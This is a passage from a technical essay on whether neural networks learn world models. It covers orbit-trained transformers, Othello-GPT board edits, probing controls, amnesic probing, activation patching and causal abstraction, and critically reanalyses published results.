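However, pretraining evidently gives a network useful information about the board that the two scores do not measure. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three ordinary functions of the board, such as which colour has more tiles. They combined the two scores into a ratio and reported its correlations with performance on these tasks as 0.46 to 0.97, without signs. They concluded that networks with better scores transfer better. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes but the opposite conclusion, because a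 higher ratio went with lower accuracy across the ten networks. The pretrained transformer identified the majority colour 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, even though the untrained one had the higher ratio.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

For orbits, the state is continuous and consists of the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun, and the two masses. The invented tasks were linear functions of this state. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 such tasks and measured how well its answers for one orbit predicted its answers for another. They did the same for a reference model that received the true state. The two sets of results would have matched if the transformer had generalised from the state, but it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

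They also tested the transformer's predictions of force directly. First they fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force poorly at the other points. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. To find the law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct law is that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

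Symbolic regression on five samples of the transformer's predictions produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three did not contain the distance. For the reference model, which averaged the two training cases closest in true state, the same method recovered the correct law in all five samples. Another attempt on the transformer, using pairs of bodies of similar mass, also gave a wrong law.

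The reference model shows that the examples were sufficient and that symbolic regression could find the law. However, it had the advantage of receiving the masses and velocities, which the transformer had to infer from positions. Its success doesn't show that another network trained on orbits would have passed.

The experiment supports the conclusion that the fine-tuned network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. The five formulas don't support the further claim by Vafa and colleagues that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The samples were random draws from the same test set, and the predictions all came from the same fine-tuned network, which is a single function. If no short formula fits that function well, the best-fitting one will vary from sample to sample by chance.

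A reference model can also help locate a fault. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained three kinds of agent on simple physical control tasks, giving some agents images and others the true physical state. Some agents given images earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. The versions given the true state predicted better, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in extracting quantities such as velocity from images.

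### Whether fine-tuning did the damage

A network might encode force and then lose it during fine-tuning. To check this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They tested on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range. A linear probe on the original network's activations gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Fine-tuning also made speed and distance harder to read from the affected layers, but not mass.

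They attribute the loss to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system. It cannot fully explain the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues drew the systems for the formula experiment from the original range of star masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested their networks on a supernova simulation that none of them predicted well. The energy read by a linear probe correlated with the true energy at about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned to estimate energy during the test.

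The two groups are measuring different things. Leaving the weights alone makes sense for a scientist who wants to extract a law from an existing network, but an engineer who plans to fine-tune the network cares how it behaves afterwards and has little use for encoded knowledge that fine-tuning removes. Even the more favourable result is far from an exact law. A correlation of 0.91 means that the probe accounts for about 83% of the variation in force, and its average error was about a quarter of the true value.

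### Kepler's model instead of Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the network's failure to learn mechanics to three design choices, the first of which is dividing coordinates into bins. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. From the lists in the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, Liu and colleagues could recover a bin's coordinate only with an R² of about 0.86. On a map of the recovered coordinates, points from a circular orbit fell into four blurred clouds.

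Experiments with small networks and simple waves suggested why so much data had not been enough. The error in the map, 1 − R², was roughly

0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to undo this.

Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, since force depends on distance. That seems too strong, because a network whose predictions have an R² above 0.9999 must encode positions accurately in some form, even if a linear readout of its first layer cannot recover them.

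Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as continuous numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had tried and found worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, sometimes until a planet's predicted path runs into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. Once they tuned the amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every data size they tried.

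Accurate forecasts still did not bring Newton's model with them. That depended on the third choice, the context length, or how many past positions the network sees:

| Context length | R² for reading force | R² for reading the ellipse's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long context produces a Keplerian one. The long-context network forecast better. They attribute this to its robustness to noise, because an ellipse fitted to many points depends less on any one of them. Someone who chose between these networks by forecasting accuracy would therefore choose the one in which force is harder to read.

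In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu concludes that "world models are not unique", because many models may perform equally well when a network has only one task. He suggests training on more varied tasks, since Newton's laws still apply to chaotic motion but ellipses are useless there. This agrees with the reasoning behind the inductive bias probe, although Liu and colleagues did not run that test on their own networks. Their simulated sun always had the same mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on the planet's position. The experiment therefore could not show whether a network had learned how force depends on the masses.

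### Reading force and using it

All the evidence for a Newtonian network comes from linear probes, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so it is still unclear whether the network uses force to make its predictions.

There is a particular reason for caution with orbits. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's motion approximately satisfies

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

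Rearranging this gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. If a layer linearly encodes the two latest positions and the predicted next one, a linear probe can recover approximate force from that layer, regardless of how the network made the prediction. The approximation is rough for the tightest orbits in the experiment, so it probably doesn't explain an R² of 0.999, though it might explain part of the 0.9 in the long-context network.

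Ziming Liu and co-authors set a higher standard in an earlier study of oscillators, according to IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics. They ranked successful probing as weak evidence that a network uses a method, and predictable changes in the output after an edit as the strongest evidence.

The closest later experiment, reported by Liao and Cao (2026) in *The Objective Decides*, made such edits to other quantities. They trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, found the direction in the activations that best encoded a conserved quantity, replaced its value with that from another state, and measured how the prediction changed. For a planet-like system under inverse-square gravity, a probe recovered energy with an R² of 0.80, but the change in the output had a correlation of only −0.02 with the change in energy. For angular momentum in a related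 system, the probe's R² was 0.99 and the correlation was 0.02. The networks encoded both quantities, but their predictions appeared to hardly depend on the values along those directions.

This doesn't settle the question about force. A network that receives a planet's position and velocity can predict the next step without computing its energy, but it needs the acceleration or something equivalent. Liao and Cao also warn that their test can mislead when a quantity is a linear function of the output, because changing the quantity then automatically shifts the output. Acceleration is nearly a linear function of the output.

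A convincing edit would have to be made in an early layer, before the predicted position is readable. The experimenter would change the encoded force, leave the encoded positions alone, and check whether the predicted position moves by (Δt)² times the change in acceleration. An edit along a random direction would provide a comparison. For the long-context network, the experimenter would change the encoded length of the ellipse and check whether the forecast follows the new ellipse. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either experiment. *LAWFUL*, by Chen, Parker and Arora, offers a general framework for testing whether a network uses a physical law across the range where the law holds, but demonstrates it on the Doppler effect in radar data.

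## Probing activations for facts about the world

The claim that a network trained on orbits has a Newtonian model is based on probes that predict force from its activations. A probe can score well because the network computed the fact, because the fact was already easy to read from the input, or because the probe itself computed it. Only comparisons can show which of these explanations apply.

### The procedure

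Suppose someone wants to know whether a language model's activations encode each word's part of speech.

1. Choose the variable and label it without using the network. Here, people tag every word in a set of sentences as a noun, a verb and so on.
2. Choose the layer to read from. Anyone who tries several layers should choose between them on separate validation data, because the best of many scores is partly luck.
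3. Choose the probe class. A linear probe computes weighted sums of the activations. A small neural network can find less direct encodings, but it can also do more of the work itself.
4. Run the network with its weights frozen, record the activations, fit the probe on some sentences and score it on the others. Related examples, such as frames from one game, should stay on the same side of the split.
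5. Fit the same kind of probe again in conditions where the network's training could not have helped.

| Fit the probe again on | A high score there suggests that |
|---|---|
| The raw input | the fact was easy to read before the network did anything |
| An untrained network of the same design | the fact becomes readable without training |
| The same activations, with labels shuffled among examples | test data leaked into training, or the scoring is faulty |
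| The same activations, with a control task | the probe can memorise its way to a high score |

The score from always guessing the commonest label should appear beside these.

### When the probe does the work

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a 2018 language model. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "river" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

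| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, because shuffled labels follow no rule, and even a probe with a large memory does badly on new sentences.

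Hewitt and Liang also kept ELMo's trained word vectors but gave the layers above them random weights. A linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6, compared with 96.6% and 31.4 on ELMo's trained second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training this layer would seem to have achieved almost nothing, but the higher selectivity suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. However, the selectivity of 20.6 with random layers shows that the layers need not have learned the property.

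Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the real tag of a word like "love" depends on context, but control tasks give it the same tag in every sentence, so the best solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

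Controls seem better when they are designed around the shortcut the probe is most likely to take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. For the controls, the experimenters therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

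### When the input does the work

Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could read a place's coordinates from the activations that its name produced in the language model Llama-2. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of this required a language model, using static word vectors for comparison. These are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to occur near a given word. Another version of the comparison used one vector per Wikipedia article, which separates places that share a name.

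| What the probe reads | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static vector for the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km |

About half of the variation in location can therefore be predicted without running any network on the name. Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia. Their R² does match, but their typical error is twice as large. R² gives heavy weight to the worst errors, so two sets of predictions can have the same R² even if one is usually much closer to the true locations.

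High scores also require less geographic information than one might expect. A predictor that is given only a place's country, and guesses the average position of that country's places in the training data, reaches an R² of at least 0.96, which is higher than Llama-2's score. When Barenholtz tested probes on a continent missing from their training data, the probes for every representation did worse than guessing the average location. This is a severe test for a linear probe, but a probe should do better if the representation contains a real map.

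### A world model as a diagram

Li and colleagues turn some of these comparisons into a definition. The world is in some state w, and observing it produces the network's input, α(w). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if a simple readout g recovers a simplified description φ(w) of the world:

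g(f₁(α(w))) ≈ φ(w).

Describing the world directly gives about the same result as observing it, running the first part of the network on the observation, and applying the readout g to the activations. The readout has to come from a class chosen in advance, such as linear functions, because an unrestricted g could itself compute the description.

For the sentiment neuron in the network trained on Amazon reviews, w includes the reviewer's feelings, the input is the review's text, φ is a human label for its sentiment, and g picks out one neuron. Li and colleagues then add conditions:

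- The world model is "learned" if no comparably simple function of the input gives the same readout.
- It is "emergent" if no simple function of the output does. A network trained to classify sentiment would fail this condition.
- It is "causal" if the simplified description determines some varying aspect of the output. Here the aspect is the tone of the generated text, as human readers judge it.

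Whether the neuron counts as learned depends on which class of functions of the input it is compared with. It easily predicts sentiment better than any single input character, because no single character reveals a review's sentiment. A weighted count of positive and negative words would be a harder baseline to beat, and is the right one to use. The neuron was a state-of-the-art sentiment predictor when first reported, which suggests that it would beat this baseline too.

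Li and colleagues mention the coordinates of places as a case that still needed this work, and Barenholtz has done some of it. A linear probe on the average of Llama-2's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, had an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. In a later layer, the R² was 0.88 for both. The layers make location easier to read, mainly by placing names in the right country.

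Comparing a probe on the activations with a probe on the raw input matters for physical systems too. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that a long enough window of observations usually contains the system's full state, even if each observation is a single number. The activations of a network trained on such windows may therefore contain the state even if the network has not learned to extract it.

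Ordinary inputs can't establish the causal condition, because the neuron and the tone might agree only because both depend on the text so far. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether the relation also holds for activations that no input would produce. Fixing the neuron at zero or one is such a test, and the tone followed the fixed value. The neuron is only a partial causal model, since it doesn't determine the next character. A "causally complete" model would determine the entire output.

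The definition leaves out the effects of actions, so a robot vacuum cleaner could satisfy it by encoding its position on a floor plan, even if nothing inside it predicted where a left turn would lead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed an example by giving a planner the exact state of a simulated cart and pole but adding noise to its predictions of how that state would change. Probes recovered the current state perfectly at every noise level, but the planner's reward fell.

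### Amnesic probing

One can test whether a network uses a property by removing the property and checking how the network's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They fitted a linear probe for the property to the final activations, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

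Before any deletion, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

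Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations harmed its predictions far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about where phrases start did no harm, although a probe could read that information well. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but its last step evidently does not depend on them.

Elazar and colleagues also report almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion across six properties. This result depends on using accuracy as the measure, and always guessing the most common label is 86.1% accurate for named entities. Using each probe's gain over that baseline instead gives a rank correlation of about 0.77. Six properties are too few to settle how strong the link is, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a network may not use what a probe can read. *Mechanisms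 vs. Outcomes* (2025) also found that probes for sentence structure failed to explain how well language models did on tests of grammar.

The deletion method can itself cause damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with 45 parts of speech. The original method needed 765 deletions and left word accuracy at 14.6%, but random deletions left it at 4.9%, so the result was no longer evidence that BERT used part of speech. Two methods that delete only one direction per class left accuracy at 65.4% and 71.0%, while matching random deletions left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use part of speech, but removing it lowers accuracy by closer to 25 points than the original 82.

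Deleting too little is also misleading. If a network stores the same fact in two places and an experimenter deletes only the copy that the probe reads, the network may still use the other. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted a single probe direction from several small networks and fitted a new probe each time. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. A small drop in performance after such a deletion is therefore no evidence that the network does not use the fact. Fitting a new probe after the deletion would reveal that the fact can still be read from the activations.

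### Probes of two game simulators

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise from an image. The table shows the R² of linear probes for the game Breakout, using the best layer of each trained network:

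| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The paddle and score are just as readable from the pixels, so they do not count as learned in Li and colleagues' sense. The comparison is doubtful for the ball's position, where the result looks more impressive, because the pixel probe probably overfitted. Its R² was below zero, meaning it did worse than a linear probe with all its weights set to zero, which always guesses the average. Each probe had about 8,000 training frames, a frame has at least 4,096 pixel values, and the single fixed penalty on large weights may have been too weak. Tuning the penalty separately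 for each kind of input would make the comparison fairer.

Most of what IRIS encodes about the ball also comes from compressing the image. Probing the compressed frame already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised it only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer concentrates on changes over time, which probes of single frames could miss.

In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, while a small neural network probe reached 0.91. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. That is too strong for a linear probe, because the layers that follow can also read information nonlinearly. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the more careful claim that a negative linear result shows only that the property is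 not linearly decodable at that point. Zhang calls the neural probe's advantage over the linear one a "selectivity gap", but Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure, and the study has no control task like theirs.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses the representations. However, larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

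### Separating the model's learning from the probe's

A probe with enough capacity can compute a fact itself from information that the network only passes along. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, devised a control for this. They trained a transformer on a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each example contained the program and the first and last grids, but none in between. They then probed for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action. The probe might read the actions from the activations and compute the robot's movements itself.

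To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the network's activations and changed the meaning of the actions used to make the labels. In the alternative world, "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. They trained a second probe on the alternative labels and calculated

accuracy with real labels − accuracy with alternative labels.

The two worlds should be equally difficult for a probe that simulates the robot without relying on what the network learned. Jin and Rinard proved that if the probe is more accurate for the real world than for the alternative, some of its accuracy comes from what the network learned, provided the alternative meets certain conditions, roughly that it is no harder than the real world.

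With a probe that had one hidden layer, the results were approximately:

| Robot's state | Accuracy with real labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 actions, as in the final grids seen in training | 48% | 12 points |
| After 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions | 52% | 4 points |

The difference suggests that the network encodes less about the states that never appeared as final grids in its training, whereas accuracy alone suggests that it encodes more.

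Unlike random tags, the alternative labels have as much structure as the real ones, so the control is not just a test of memory. But it requires a plausible alternative world, and it is not obvious, to take Jin and Rinard's example, what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. The result also depends on which alternative is chosen. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right turns, the differences were close to zero, which they attribute to the robot's path usually being a mirror image of the original. A positive difference is therefore informative, but a difference of zero does not show that the network learned nothing.

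### What a good score supports

If a probe scores well on new data, and well above its score on a suitable control task, that is evidence that the activations contain the information in a form simple enough for that class of probe to read. If the score also clearly beats fair comparisons with the raw input and an untrained network, training probably made the information easier to read. These results don't show whether the network uses the information, or whether the rest of a system can use it well. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a model for pushing an object into place. The versions' probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in R², but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. The planner chose actions by measuring distances between activations, and those distances ranked plans better in some versions than in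 others.

A probe score also cannot show that the variable is a cause in the world. In the clinic example, a probe for severity would get the same score whichever of the three mechanisms had produced the records.

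## Changing activations to see what the model uses

Amnesic probing deletes information from a network and measures how much worse the network performs. In this and related experiments, a researcher runs a network partway, changes some activations and then runs the remaining layers. Because the researcher sets the activations from outside, any difference in the output is caused by the edit and not by a hidden common cause. How much we can learn from the effect about how the network normally works depends on the kind of edit and on what the edited run is compared with.

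### Four kinds of edit

Let Y(x) be a score computed from the model's output on input x, such as how strongly a language model prefers one answer to another. Let h(x) be the activations of the part of the model under study.

- Ablation replaces h(x) with a constant, usually zero or the average of h over many inputs. It estimates how much performance falls when this part stops responding to the input.
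- Activation patching copies in the value from a second input, x′. It estimates Y(x; h ← h(x′)) − Y(x), which is how far the difference in h alone moves the output.
- Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction, so that h(x) becomes h(x) + αv. It estimates how the output changes with the dose α.
- An interchange intervention is a patch with a prediction attached. The researcher proposes an algorithm, copies the activations that supposedly hold one of its variables, and checks whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The estimate is the share of swaps in which the two agree.

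These quantities can differ even for a very simple part. Suppose Y = 3h + 1, and h is 2 on the input of interest, 5 on another input and 1 on average. Y starts at 7. Setting h to zero lowers Y to 1, setting h to its average lowers it to 4, patching from the other input raises it to 16, and steering by one unit raises it to 10. "The effect of h" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify what replaces h. Averaged over all inputs, the change from setting h to its average is zero here, because the rises cancel the falls. A study that uses this kind of ablation should measure lost accuracy or the size of the change, not its signed average.

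### A fact stored twice

Suppose a network stores one fact in two places, h1 and h2, and its output is h1 OR h2. On ordinary inputs, h1 and h2 are either both on or both off. The table also shows what would happen if the output were h1 AND h2.

| Starting state | Edit | Output with OR | Output with AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | Switch h1 off | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Both on | Switch both off | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
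| Both off | Switch h1 on | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Both off | Switch both on | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

With OR, removing h1 when both copies are on changes nothing, but switching it on when both are off flips the output. So h1 is sufficient for the output but not necessary, while with AND it is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who only ablates components would call h1 irrelevant in the OR network, and one who only switches them on would call it irrelevant in the AND network.

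Patching h1 from an input where the fact holds into one where it doesn't tests sufficiency, and patching in the other direction tests necessity. Ordinary inputs can't distinguish the two networks, because h1 and h2 are equal on those inputs, so OR and AND give the same output.

### Testing an algorithm

A patch alone shows that a component matters. Showing what the component computes requires a prediction that could fail. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and a simple algorithm as causal models. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on groups of activations.

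Their worked example is a task with four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. An obvious algorithm computes A (are the first two shapes equal?), then B (are the last two equal?), and then checks whether A and B agree. The test of B goes as follows:

1. Propose an alignment. Here, four neurons in the first hidden layer hold A and another four hold B.
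2. Choose a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. A is true and B is false, so the answer is "false".
3. Choose a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. A is false and B is true, so the answer is again "false".
4. Ask the algorithm what follows from putting the source's B into the base. A and B are now both true, so the answer should be "true".
5. Copy the four B neurons from the source run into the base run and see whether the network outputs "true".

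Neither input produces "true" alone, so the network cannot pass the test by copying the answer for either input. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, which make 6,561 pairs of base and source, or 531,441 combinations if A and B come from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand to implement the algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's on every swap.

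For trained networks, researchers usually sample swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy on the task. A high score is therefore informative only if many of the swaps should change the answer.

A trained network rarely stores each variable in its own neurons. Distributed alignment search, which found the most effective sentiment direction in the film-review experiments, handles this by learning a rotation of the activations. It swaps some of the rotated coordinates, then rotates back. Training adjusts only the rotation, leaving the network's weights fixed, until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. The researcher then scores the rotation on new swaps.

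### Othello-GPT and the edited board

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs as well as on which squares are full. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, never a board or the rules.

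The trained network's top prediction broke the rules 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate over all layers.

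| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Small neural network | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The second probe could read the board from the trained network, but that left open whether the network used it. The edit worked like this:

1. Give the network a partial game and read the board with the probe.
2. Choose one square to change, for instance from white to black, and work out which moves would be legal on the altered board.
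3. At a middle layer, adjust the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe reports the altered board.
4. Run the next layer, adjust its activations in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Take the network's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and count the wrong inclusions and the omissions.

The edit has to continue through the layers because each one also reads activations from earlier moves, which still carry the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc. In their later paper on world models, Li and colleagues compare the activations to scratch paper on which several layers build and use the board at the same time. Editing a single layer had some effect, but editing several worked better.

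On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, predictions from the edited activations averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored against the altered board. On 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Each wrongly included move comes with an omitted one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that the network named exactly the right moves for at least 94% of the reachable boards. The low error on unreachable boards is strong evidence that the network was not looking up familiar positions.

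Li and colleagues had less need of a random edit as a control than most such studies, because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular altered board. They also edited the network's representation of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the top move changed. The squares that made the move legal had the largest effects. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares also affected the probability, which makes sense for a network that imitates strong players.

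### Later work on the board

The first probe was nonlinear, so it might have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about the experiment. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% when the labels were colours.

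A linear probe fails on the colour labels because it cannot compute whether two separate facts match. A black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones, so finding a disc's colour requires matching whose disc it is with whether the turn is odd or even.

This discovery also made the edit simpler. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" at every layer changed a disc's owner, and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Adding a fixed vector involves far less computation than an optimisation guided by a neural network, so the edit's success is harder to attribute to the editing method.

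*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a demanding baseline, the accuracy one can reach by predicting the board from the moves alone, as if no disc ever changed colour. Only accuracy above this baseline counts as evidence that the network tracks the flips. By this standard too, the claim of a world model is strongest for "mine" and "yours".

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board, which is evidence about what the models represent. *MetaOthello* (2026) goes further by editing the represented board in networks trained on more than one set of rules. A probe fitted to the classic game could edit the board of a variant about as well as the variant's own probe. The two probes' directions were only moderately similar, so comparing them would have understated how much the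 games shared.

Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer of OthelloGPT from which they could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest from which they could read all the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move onwards, they could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the full board. The common summary that the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves, given for example in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is therefore too simple for the end of the game. Yet editing the board in end games still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors.

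They suggest that the network has several circuits, and that late in the game, when few squares are empty, it can often find legal moves by a shortcut. If so, the end game is a real example of the OR network. Changing the network's representation of the board is sufficient to change the moves it predicts, but it may not need the complete board to predict them.

### Using the board without learning from it

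The success of these edits is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' finding, from their inductive bias probe, that networks trained on Othello did not rely on the board when they adapted to new tasks. A board edit tests layers that already convert the board into legal moves, whereas fine-tuning can use anything in the activations, including the legal moves those layers have computed. Fine-tuning therefore need not use the board, but nobody seems to have traced which activations it used.

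The board-editing experiments measure errors in the network's predicted set of legal moves, so they cannot show whether the network treats two boards differently when both allow the same moves. The fine-tuned networks were worst at distinguishing such boards. The linear probes show that the activations do distinguish them, but not that the trained network uses the distinction.

### Edits to video models and simulated physics

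Researchers can make unusually clear predictions in Othello because a program can list the legal moves on any board. For models of video and motion, they rely more on control edits.

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* studies Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, using 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. A probe read the direction of motion with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. The researchers found a subspace (a set of directions in the activations) that carried this information, and compared several interventions on it with four matched controls. Ablating this subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of ablating random directions in the activations.

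The subspace took up 57% of the model's dimensions, about 580 of 1,024. A subspace this large must be compared with a control of the same size, because deleting hundreds of random directions was enough to ruin BERT's predictions in the amnesic probing experiments. The ratio also doesn't measure absolute size, as 43 times a tiny effect may still be small. The ratio fell to 5.3 on real video and was 54 in a larger version of the model.

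When the researchers tested how well the subspace transferred to other conditions, the subspaces overlapped only moderately (0.35 on their scale) but retained 99% of the causal effect. They take this to mean that the causal structure is more stable than its geometry. It also means that quite different subspaces have nearly the same causal effect, which is a reason to be cautious about calling any of them "the" representation of motion.

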